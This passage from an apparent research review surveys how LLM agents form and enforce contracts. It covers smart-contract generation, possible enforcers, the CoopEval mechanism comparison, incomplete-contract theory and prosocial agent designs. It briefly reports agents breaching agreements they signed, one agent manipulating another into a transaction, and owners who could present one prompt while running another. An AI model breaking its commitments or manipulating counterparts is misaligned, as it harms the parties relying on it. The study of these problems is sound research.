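Asking another model to check the code was unreliable. A language model caught 65% of the mistakes the researchers had planted, but it also raised false alarms about 80% of unaltered contracts. An automated security review reduced the share of matching steps from 95.3% to 82.5%. Another model examined a sample of the changes in behaviour and judged that 80% broke a stated requirement. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend asking the client about security concerns instead of letting software rewrite the contract.

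These figures don't directly measure how often negotiating agents would end up with the wrong contract. Some mismatches came from details the descriptions had never specified, such as the exact form of a command, and many descriptions contradicted the original code. But the simulated client could read that code and answer accurately, while two agents that had just negotiated a deal might give different answers.

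Two older studies found similar problems. *On LLM-Assisted Generation of Smart Contracts from Business Processes* (2025) tested code for 165 business processes. The best models scored at least 0.8 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, but the paper calls this too unreliable for code that handles money. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated By Large Language Models* (2025) examined a legal agreement that could unfold in 12 ways. Claude Sonnet's code correctly implemented six of them. The other models' code implemented none, because it lacked the pause function, which was the last step in every permitted sequence of events.

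### Who could enforce the agreement

Even a correct contract needs an enforcer with the right information and powers. There are four main possibilities:

| Enforcer | What it must observe | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | Deliveries and payments on its own system | The parties' accounts, or their actions on the system |
| **Smart contract with a deposit** | Recorded data, or reports from a trusted source | The deposited money |
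| **Court acting on an agent's owner** | Evidence of the terms, the breach and the owner's identity | The owner's assets |
| **Agent built to follow an agreed text** | Its own planned actions and the facts that the text makes relevant | Its own actions |

In the earlier example, where the supplier's agent promised ten reports for a total of 15, a platform could hold the customer's money and release 1.5 as each report arrived. It could also reverse payments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that users could agree to cancel a transaction if an independent monitor found that one agent had manipulated the other into it. But easy reversals would make sellers' income less certain and give owners less reason to supervise their agents. The parties must also trust the platform to be impartial, and the platform cannot stop them from breaking promises elsewhere.

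A smart contract could hold the same deposit without giving a platform's staff control of the money, but it cannot check facts outside its own records. If it released payment whenever a file arrived, a supplier could send ten empty files and collect the full 15. The parties would need a trusted source to confirm that each report was acceptable, and that source could make mistakes or favour one side. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* identifies this dependence on reliable outside information as a main limit on smart contracts.

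A court can consider evidence about the quality of the reports, interpret a vague promise and order payment from assets that nobody deposited. But the injured party must first find someone to sue. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss registering every contracting agent to a person or company legally accountable for its actions. They point out that the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or control. It also usually limits an owner's liability to acts the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to perform. The scope of that authority is unclear when the agent was told only to make money.

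Hadfield and Koh also consider letting an agent be sued in its own name, as a corporation can. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize, and the injured party could recover no more than those assets were worth. Either way, a lawsuit over one missing report would probably cost far more than the 1.5 at stake. Courts are therefore better suited to large breaches, or to disputes that combine many small ones.

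Agents could also be designed to refuse to breach. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use agents that follow instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. States could then commit to how their agents will behave with less intrusive monitoring, although technical and legal problems remain unsolved. A similar agent could be bound by a private contract instead of a treaty. This would prevent more breaches than a penalty that arrives later, but the agent would have to interpret the contract correctly and keep following it under pressure from its owner. Ordinary instructions do not guarantee that it will. In ContractSim, telling agents never to be the first to breach made breaches much rarer but did not eliminate them.

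The other party would also need proof that the agent worked this way and that its owner couldn't act through another agent. The owner of a supplier agent could collect the tenth payment and shut the agent down before it sent the tenth report. The customer would then be missing a report even though the agent never chose to breach.

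## Welfare compared across mechanisms in the same games

Talk, payments and enforced contracts have each raised joint payoffs among LLM agents, but mostly in different games, with different models and instructions. A fair comparison changes only the mechanism. CoopEval makes this comparison for four mechanisms: repeated play, reputation, mediators, and contracts with side payments. Under each mechanism, agents can still act as they would in the original game, and they receive no payoffs from outside it.

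### Games, models and rules

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas. One is the base Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other three work as follows:

- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would do well at 5, but undercutting by 1 always pays, so in the only equilibrium both name 2.
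- In the trust game, player 1 decides whether to invest money with player 2, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each 10. If player 2 keeps everything, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 20. In equilibrium player 1 doesn't invest, player 2 wouldn't share, and each gets 4.
- In the public goods game, three agents each keep one unit or put it in a pot that grows by half and pays out equally. A contributed unit returns only 0.5 to its contributor.

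The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral labels. Every combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed every round. The agents made more than 50,000 decisions.

Repeated games had a continuation probability of 0.8. The researchers ran 15 rounds and weighted each by its chance of being reached, rather than ending games at random. Agents saw the last three rounds. Under the reputation mechanism, an agent met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent games (first-order information). In the higher-order version, it also saw the games of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners.

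For the other two mechanisms, the agents wrote the rules. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and then they all voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A mediator specified which action it would take for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. A contract assigned a whole number to each action. If the number was positive, the other agents paid that amount to whoever took the action, and if it was negative, they collected it from that agent. For example, in the base game, a contract with +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting makes a lone defector pay its partner a total of 2. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

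### What the theorem guarantees

CoopEval's theorem implies that mediation and contracts can each support mutual cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium in all four games. Repetition and reputation with higher-order information can too, if δ is high enough.

Throughout the proof, the agents aim for the good outcome and fall back on the bad equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. In repeated games, this is grim trigger. A mediator cooperates only if every agent delegates to it, and a contract lets each agent that does its part collect a large sum from each of the others. The vote changes little because each agent proposes and approves only the rule that works. If a different rule wins, all the agents ignore it and defect.

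Reputation requires more information. Suppose A is about to meet B, who defected last round against C. B may have exploited C, or it may have punished C for an earlier defection. In the proof, every agent starts "good" and becomes "bad" only if it fails to cooperate when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. A needs C's history as well as B's to work out B's label, which is why the theorem requires higher-order information. If agents see only their partners' own games, Tewolde and colleagues can guarantee a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. The same limit applies to both repetition and reputation when agents see only a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiment.

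The grim-trigger formula puts the minimum δ for cooperation in the repeated games at 0.25 for the Traveller's Dilemma, 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 for the trust game, so a δ of 0.8 is more than enough in all four.

But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one mechanism to do better than another.

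### Welfare under each mechanism

The table shows mean normalised welfare. The figures for single games convert the average payoffs to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Public goods | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | **0.072** |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | **0.587** |
| **Reputation, first-order** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | **0.321** |
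| **Reputation, higher-order** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | **0.227** |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | **0.695** |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | **0.801** |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including the models that did not reason before answering. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game and earned the least.

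Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Repetition scored highest in the trust game, and its score in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be low by chance. When the researchers varied δ and the number of visible rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four other settings scored between 0.84 and 0.86, about the same as contracts.

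In the trust game, normalised welfare measures only how often player 1 invested, because the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever player 1 invests, even if player 2 keeps everything. An outcome in which player 1 invests and loses everything therefore counts as a complete success.

As a check, Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and gives each player 5. Agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, the least effective mechanism, and 4.96 with first-order reputation, the most effective. Contracts were also the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen still scored low. Both averaged 3.53, compared with 3.25 and 3.56 respectively without a mechanism. The contract payments may have complicated a game in which players only needed confidence that the other would cooperate.

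### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Once a good contract is in force, cooperating can be an agent's best action whatever the others do, so the agent needn't predict their choices. Writing such a contract is harder, and how hard depends on the game. In the public goods game, contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, so even the smallest whole-number difference between the payments for contributing and withholding is enough. In that game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. In the trust game, player 2 gains 10 by keeping the returns, so the payments for the two actions must differ by at least 10. Claude's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

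One bad proposal does limited harm because the agents choose among several. If each of two agents independently writes a workable contract 80% of the time, they have at least one workable contract to choose from in 96% of games. In most settings, the agents unanimously approved a proposal in 70% to 90% of votes. The two exceptions were mediation in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game, both of which also scored worse than at least one alternative.

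Mediation depends more on what the agents expect of each other. In the trust game, no mediator can make delegating the best choice in every case. When only player 1 delegates, the mediator must either withhold the investment or make it. If it withholds and the partner shares, player 1 gets 6 instead of the 10 it would have got by investing. If it invests and the partner keeps the returns, player 1 gets 0 instead of the 4 it would have got by withholding. Delegating therefore makes sense for an agent only if it expects its partner to delegate too.

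GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best action but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Larger groups are more likely to include an unreliable model. If two of six models are unreliable, a random pair includes neither 44% of the time, while a random group of three includes neither 30% of the time. This may explain much of mediation's low score in the public goods game.

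Under repetition, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the Traveller's Dilemma and the public goods game. Most models did so even more often under reputation, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This gives an agent little reason to build a good record. The models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of reputation decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde suggests that extra history can become clutter, which would explain why higher-order information worsened results even though the theorem requires it.

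In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score for first-order reputation fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9, the opposite of what theory predicts. The scoring could explain part of this, because a lower δ gives more weight to early rounds. If cooperation fades over time, lowering δ raises the score even when the agents behave the same way.

The models also differed greatly in how much they earned. On the same scale, averaged over the four games:

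| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points. Claude averaged 0.85, which is less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes. Claude's result varied greatly between runs, but the researchers found it overly generous under some contracts. Total welfare doesn't show this difference between the models, because payments between agents cancel out.

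### When better-scoring models spread

Owners may switch to whichever model earns most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory where strategies that score above average become more common. They gave the six models equal shares of a population and updated the shares 1,000 times. If one model keeps earning 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step, or nearly 150-fold over 50 steps. Payoffs change along with the shares because each model meets a different mix of partners.

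Average normalised welfare then rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation, because partners change every round, so there are no fixed pairings to score.

Welfare rose most under repetition, from 0.33 to 0.99 in the public goods game and from 0.36 to 1.00 in the Traveller's Dilemma. It rose because models that cooperated well with one another replaced the rest, not because any model learned. The earlier ranking of repetition, mediation and contracts therefore largely reflects how well each works when partners are unreliable. Among the models that survive selection, the three mechanisms work almost equally well.

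Selection can also remove models that free-ride on others. Qwen's average of 1.78 in the public goods game with contracts fell to 1.47 in the final population. However, the simulation included only six general-purpose models, so near-perfect welfare in this population doesn't rule out that a new agent built to exploit the winners could do better than any of them.

### Limits of the comparison

Three runs per combination are too few to support strong conclusions about particular models, so CoopEval relies on averages. Those averages cover only four games. The gap of about 0.11 between contracts and mediation is small compared with the differences between games, so another set of games could reverse their order. The gap between either of them and reputation is much more reliable. Tewolde also warns that CoopEval tests particular versions of each mechanism. For example, a reputation system that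 gave agents a shared rule for judging past conduct might work much better.

Enforcement in CoopEval took no points from the agents and never failed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents averaged 1.84 points with contracts and 1.77 with repetition. If writing and enforcing a contract took more than 0.07 points from each agent per game, repetition would be the better choice for agents that expect to meet again. Agents that meet once could each give up to about 0.75 points for a contract before they would do better with no mechanism.

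The contracts were also lists of numbers, so nobody had to extract terms from a conversation. The agents could not exchange messages. Newer models have been released since the test, and more capable models might use reputation better or find weaknesses in the winning contracts.

CoopEval has no unenforced agreements, which is a larger gap for the question of enforcement. Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk because defecting remains the dominant action however much agents talk. The theory is sound, but whether LLM agents behave this way has to be tested. Agents with contracts also proposed terms, voted on them and signed them, while agents without a mechanism did none of this, so some of the rise from 0.072 to 0.801 could come from stating a shared plan and some from the payments.

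### Studies of contracts with and without enforcement

Early work on LLM agents compared enforced contracts with no contracts. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave GPT-4 agents "commitment devices", contracts whose payments a program carried out after each round. The researchers fixed the form of each contract, and an agent chosen at random set the size of the payment. They ran each of two simple games ten times:

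| Game | Reward per agent without contracts | Reward per agent with contracts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 30 | 200% |
| Public goods | 12 | 16.8 | 40% |

Percentage increases depend on where a game's payoff scale starts, so the fivefold difference does not mean that contracts worked five times better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding 10 to every payoff in that game would leave its incentives unchanged but cut the increase from 200% to 100%. Under the stated formula for the public goods game, each agent earns 20 a round when all contribute fully. If the table reports rewards per round, normalised welfare in that game rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The agents were already contributing a good deal without contracts, unlike the newer models in CoopEval.

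All agents contributed fully in 80% of the public goods runs with contracts. In one failed run, an agent rejected the contract and contributed nothing, and the others began to copy that agent. It's unclear how many agents had to accept a contract for it to take effect. Yan and colleagues describe acceptance as unanimous, but in their sample prompt a majority is enough, so a contract would also bind agents that had rejected it.

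They also ran 20-round games in which agents harvest apples that grow back faster when more are left. With contracts, the average reward rose from 2.58 to 3.43, and the apples ran out in round 18 instead of round 13. Agents did worse when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, much as CoopEval's models struggled with contracts in more complex games.

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) put agents in the video game Minecraft and added a system for making contracts and judging whether agents had met their terms. In one negotiation on the project page, an agent accepted terms that would leave it with 37 emeralds and its partner with 41, on the grounds that the partner would do the harder work of mining diamonds. The researchers present their findings as preliminary evidence that contracts improve outcomes.

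*Use Your Words*, a small study by Schiavone, instead tested written contracts that nothing enforced. Agents negotiated a contract for up to three turns, and another model then summarised it in a fixed template. The contract could include payments and forbidden actions. Two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, then played ten rounds. Schiavone repeated each test three times.

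In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The reasoning version cooperated with or without a contract. The other version stayed in mutual defection without a contract but reached the maximum joint payoff of 20 with one. The unenforced contract therefore raised its normalised welfare from 0 to 1.

The second game, Cash Grab, has three players who each take or wait. A lone taker gets 3, two takers get 2 each, and if all three take, nobody gets anything. With contracts, the agents together earned 25 to 30 over ten rounds, out of a possible 40. They usually agreed to take one at a time, although taking in pairs would have earned them more. Taking in pairs would also have been easier to enforce, because a third agent that joins in still gets nothing, whereas an agent that breaks the one-at-a-time agreement gets 2 instead of 0 in that round.

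These results show that an unenforced contract can help agents find a good pattern of play in a repeated game. They are weak evidence about one-shot games, because in a ten-round game an agent can respond to a breach by defecting in later rounds. As Schiavone notes, the method also had no formal way to check whether agents kept their contracts.

### What can be compared across studies

Yan and colleagues' enforced contracts and Schiavone's unenforced agreements both brought agents from poor results to full cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These results do not establish whether enforcement helps, because the two studies used different models, payoffs and negotiations, and agents who already cooperated fully without enforcement left no room for it to improve the outcome. A fair test needs a game in which unenforced agreements partly fail.

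The sizes of the welfare gains are just as hard to compare between studies. Contracts raised welfare by 0.73 in CoopEval, while the best contracts Wyse and colleagues used in CT-Bench raised the share of the maximum reward by 0.12. The agents in CT-Bench could already trade without a contract and had much less to gain. The gains from talk that Lorè and colleagues measured also cannot be subtracted from CoopEval's gains from contracts. Their agents were much smaller models, did not know how long the game would last, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma earned 5 points for defecting alone and 3 for cooperating together.

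The direction of an effect is safer to compare across studies than its size. Enforced payments improved results in CoopEval, in the games of Yan and colleagues, and in the simulations of learning agents by Christoffersen and colleagues, so the benefit is unlikely to be specific to one game or kind of agent. Comparisons within a single study are safer still if only one thing changes.

With a small change, CoopEval could supply the missing comparison between binding and non-binding agreements. Agents would propose, vote on and sign contracts as before, but the program would not make the payments. Comparing welfare under these unenforced contracts with welfare in games without a mechanism would measure the effect of the agreement alone, and comparing it with welfare under ordinary contracts would measure what enforcement adds.

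The one-shot tests of assigned promises by Shi and colleagues hint at the likely result. Gemini 3 Flash took part in those tests too, again with instructions to maximise its own payoff, and it departed from its announcements about as often as if it had ignored them. If it treated signed contracts the same way, switching off the payments would leave its welfare in one-shot games close to the 0.072 that agents reach with no mechanism.

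## Contracts that cannot cover every case

An enforcer that never makes a mistake can still enforce a bad agreement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy describe an example in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993). The retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992. Profit was easy to measure but a poor substitute for what Sears wanted from its mechanics.

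Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, explain that parties often have to use such substitutes because they may be unable to describe every relevant circumstance in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred. Economists call a contract incomplete if it omits some circumstances or does not distinguish between them. Agents may also omit circumstances they could easily have covered, as the models in ContractSim did when they wrote no clauses for missed deliveries.

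### One term for two circumstances

Suppose a supplier's agent prepares data sets for a customer's agent and can run either a full check or a quick one. Half of the data sets contain errors. The supplier finds out when it opens the file, but the customer finds out only later, when it uses the data. The enforcer can see which check the supplier ran, but never learns whether the data contained errors. The joint gain is the value to the customer minus the supplier's cost:

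| | Data with errors | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| **Full check** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| **Quick check** | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The best plan is to run a full check only when there are errors, for an average gain of (6 + 4)/2 = 5. A contract that always requires a full check yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and one that always requires a quick check yields 3. Even with perfect enforcement, the better of these two contracts loses a fifth of the possible gain.

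A contract can also state who decides. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, discusses such decision rights, which let one party choose from an allowed set. But if the price is fixed, a supplier with the right to decide will always choose the quick check because it is cheaper, and a customer with that right will always choose the full check because it is worth more. Paying the supplier extra for each full check does not help much either, because the supplier will never run one if the extra payment is below 3, will always run one if it is above 3, and has no preference at exactly 3.

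The problem would disappear if the customer knew about the errors in advance. The contract could then let the customer order a full check for an extra 3, which it would do when the full check was worth 7 more to it, but not when it was worth only 1 more. The agents would gain the full 5, even though the enforcer still could not tell the two kinds of data apart.

### When no contract is enough

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. In its model, the world can be in one of several states, with known probabilities. The enforcer can distinguish only groups of states, so a contract must apply the same rule to every state in a group. A group is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states.

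For each contract M, they measure the "cooperation gap":

Δ(M) = expected value of [highest possible welfare − welfare in the best Nash equilibrium under M]

The paper's main theorem states that this gap is positive for every available contract. The gap is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest welfare loss that any wrong choice can cause. In the data example, if the contract can only require one fixed check, this lower bound is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the loss from always requiring a full check.

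The theorem depends on a strong assumption. Under every available contract, there must be some chance of a state in which no welfare-maximising outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Once we assume this, a positive expected loss follows almost immediately. The assumption does not hold merely because the enforcer cannot tell states apart, as the contract with the customer's option shows. The useful question is therefore when the assumption is true, and Huang and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is sufficient in games where defecting is dominant:

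- The enforcer's evidence is the same whether or not an agent defects from the best outcome. Any payment under the contract is then also the same, so the agent keeps its whole gain from defecting.
- The contract cannot impose a large enough penalty. In the base game, for example, a maximum penalty of 0.8 is too small to deter defection.

These conditions are common enough for the result to matter in practice, but they do not apply to every incomplete contract.

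### Agents that care about total welfare

Huang and colleagues propose changing what the agents want. A prosocial agent in their model maximises

Vᵢ = uᵢ + λW,

where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is total welfare and λ is the weight it gives to welfare. A selfish agent has λ = 0. In the base game, defecting against a cooperator gives an agent 3 + 3λ and cooperating gives it 2 + 4λ. Against a defector, the figures are 1 + 2λ and 3λ. Cooperation is therefore dominant if λ is greater than 1. Because W includes the agent's own payoff, this means that the agent values its partner's gains more than half as much as its own.

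In the data example, suppose the supplier receives a fixed price and chooses which check to run. When the data contain errors, a full check costs the supplier 3 more but raises welfare by 4, so the supplier will run it if λ is above 3/4. When the data are clean, a full check costs more and lowers welfare, so the supplier runs the quick check. The supplier thus makes the choice that the contract could not specify, provided it knows what each check is worth to the customer.

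Huang and colleagues also prove that if a welfare-maximising outcome is already an equilibrium among selfish agents, it remains one when all agents become equally prosocial. When defecting is the dominant strategy, every agent earns more if all cooperate than in any equilibrium among selfish agents.

### Experiments with hidden effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues added a choice between high and low effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. Contracts could refer to whether an agent cooperated but not to its effort. Pairs of agents played once, in three conditions: no contract or communication, a negotiated contract that nothing enforced, and one that a program enforced. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither goal.

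The table shows how often both agents cooperated with high effort, the best joint outcome, averaged over five models:

| Game and contract | Selfish goal | No stated goal | Group goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100% |
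| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

These results compare enforced and unenforced contracts that agents negotiate in the same way, which CoopEval does not do. Enforcement clearly helped selfish agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their 10.4% rate of reaching the best outcome under unenforced contracts came entirely from GPT-5.4 Mini, and the other four models never reached it. For agents without a stated goal, unenforced contracts worked at least as well as enforced ones. This may be partly because the sample prompt for unenforced contracts tells agents to honour their commitment.

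The high scores for prosocial agents are less informative because the prompt listed all the payoffs and instructed the agents to maximise the total. Choosing the best outcome mainly required following that instruction.

The low scores for selfish agents also overstate the welfare they lost, because the measure counts every outcome except the best as a complete failure. Applying the researchers' formula to the base game, and multiplying all payoffs by 12 to avoid fractions, gives these payoffs under a contract that forces both agents to cooperate:

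| | B: high effort | B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high effort** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **A: low effort** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

Each agent prefers low effort if its partner works hard and high effort if its partner does not. In the best equilibria, one agent works hard and the other does not, for a total of 43 out of a possible 44. Without a contract, the equilibrium total is 20, so this contract could gain 23 of the possible 24 even though it cannot mention effort.

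The selfish agents did much worse than that. With enforced contracts, they earned 63% as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma as prosocial agents earned without contracts, and 87% as much in the stag hunt. Weak contracts, rather than hidden effort, caused part of the shortfall in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since agents with enforced contracts cooperated only 82% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from games without contracts, hidden effort or instructions about goals. The estimate was close to zero for four of the five models and at least 4.1 for GPT-4o. Yet models with an estimated λ near zero usually chose high effort after signing an unenforced contract, even though the contract could not mention effort. A model's behaviour without an agreement may therefore not predict its behaviour under one well.

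### Contracts for a shared lake

In a longer experiment, five agents fished from a lake that held up to 100 tons. The stock doubled each month up to that limit, so each agent could safely catch 10 tons a month, which comes to 600 tons a year for the group. In another version, the growth rate varied unpredictably. The agents could always talk, and in some games they voted on contracts each month.

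Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by an average of 120 tons. Unenforced contracts raised it by about 30 tons whether or not growth was predictable. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 tons when growth was predictable and made no clear difference when growth was unpredictable.

The main reason was excessive caution. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each member to 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. A program enforced such limits exactly, even when a larger catch would have been safe. With enforced contracts and predictable growth, the lake lasted 8.3 months on average, compared with 6.2 for selfish agents without contracts, but the agents caught less of what was available. The agents could have written an efficient contract in this version, so the loss came from poor drafting rather than from anything the enforcer could not verify.

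Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds when they knew a program would enforce it, and in 39% when nothing enforced it. A separate test with Grok 4.1 Fast changed only what the agents were told about enforcement. In one-shot games, they breached the contract 4% of the time when told it would be enforced and 27% when told it would not.

### Who would deploy prosocial agents

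The prosocial remedy has the same weakness as unconditional cooperation. Suppose two owners each choose either a selfish agent or one with λ above 1 to play the base game. The prosocial agent cooperates and the selfish one defects, so the owners face the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and each does best to deploy a selfish agent. The proof that everyone gains from prosocial agents compares all agents being prosocial with none being prosocial, so it does not show that an owner would gain by switching alone.

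Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prosocial agents can be exploited and that even one selfish agent can cause the lake to collapse. They suggest that agents inspect one another's code for evidence of prosociality before cooperating. This would raise the same difficulties as program equilibrium, because an owner might show one prompt and run another. In these experiments, a single line in the prompt determined whether an agent was selfish or prosocial, and an owner could easily change that line. Training the preference into a model would make it harder to remove, but owners could still choose a different model.

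Prosocial agents can also be misled about what others need. If the supplier in the data example relied on the customer to say how much a full check was worth, the customer could exaggerate and get one every time.

Being able to leave gives cooperative agents some protection. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes earlier work on RepuNet, a reputation system for LLM agents. Cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut trade links with defectors. But this protection does not help an agent that meets a stranger only once.

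### What a relationship can add

A continuing relationship can cover what a contract omits, because the parties can respond to facts they cannot prove to an enforcer. In the data example, the customer eventually learns whether the supplier ran the right check and can stop buying if the supplier did not.

Suppose the contract fixes a price of 5 and leaves the choice of check to the supplier. If the supplier always chooses correctly, each side gains an average of 2.5 per data set. Running a quick check on data with errors saves the supplier 3 now but loses it 2.5 in every later round. It therefore chooses correctly if

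3 ≤ 2.5 × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.55.

A formal term can make this easier. If the contract lowers the basic price to 4 and adds 2 for each full check, the average price is unchanged, but the supplier now saves only 1 by choosing the wrong check. The extra payment alone is too small to make a selfish supplier run a full check, but the value of the continuing relationship now has a smaller saving to outweigh, so the required δ falls to 0.29.

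Baker and colleagues found a similar combination at Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment. The company paid workers for each piece they produced, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

### When a partial contract weakens trust

A contract can also undermine a relationship by making its breakdown less costly. Suppose the agents in the base game cannot contract for full cooperation, but they can sign an enforceable contract to exchange standard data sets instead. This gives each of them 1.5 a round. If one defects from their informal cooperation, they will use this contract from then on, rather than falling back to mutual defection at 1 each. Cooperation then requires

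2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + 1.5δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.5) = 2/3.

Without the contract, the threshold was 1/2. The best payoff each agent can sustain now depends on δ as follows:

| Continuation probability | No contract available | Partial contract available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| From 1/2 to just below 2/3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 or more | 2 | 2 |

In the middle range of δ, having an enforceable contract available lowers total welfare from 4 to 3. At δ = 0.6, for example, an agent expects 5 from always cooperating, which is more than the 4.5 it expects from defecting without the contract but less than the 5.25 it expects from defecting with it.

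The harm depends on the contract being an alternative to informal cooperation. Suppose the contract enforces half of each favour from the start, and the agents rely on trust for the other half. The fallback payoff is still 1.5, but an agent that defects must deliver the enforced half, so it gets 2.5 instead of 3. The threshold is then (2.5 − 2)/(2.5 − 1.5) = 1/2, the same as with no contract, because the contract halves both the gain from defecting and the loss from being punished.

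Baker and colleagues studied this problem in contracts between a firm and a worker. A court can enforce a bonus based on an imperfect measure of the worker's output, but it can't verify the worker's true contribution. The firm can promise another bonus for that contribution, but it will pay only out of concern for future dealings. If it breaks this promise, the worker will accept only enforceable bonuses from then on.

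They prove that when the measure is accurate enough, the firm cannot credibly promise any bonus based on trust. An accurate measure makes the enforceable contract nearly as good as the full relationship, so the firm would lose little by breaking its promise and would save the whole bonus. Promising a smaller bonus doesn't help, because the benefits of trust shrink along with it.

The opposite can happen when the enforceable contract would not be profitable on its own. Breaking a promise then ends the relationship altogether, so a more accurate measure does not improve the fallback. It does make the relationship more valuable, which lets the firm credibly promise a larger bonus. Whether better enforcement will help agents that already trust each other therefore depends on what they would do if that trust broke down.

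### Changing the contract later

Parties to an incomplete contract can also agree to change it once they know more. Suppose the contract requires a full check and both agents can see that the data are clean. A quick check would save the supplier 3 and cost the customer 1, so any price cut between 1 and 3 makes both better off. By changing the contract in this way, the agents could recover the loss of 1 that the fixed term causes.

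This fails if only the supplier knows about the errors. A quick check would save the supplier 3 whether or not the data were clean, so it could offer a discount of 2 in both cases. The customer would lose an average of (1 + 7)/2 = 4 in value by accepting every time, which is more than the discount, so it would refuse.

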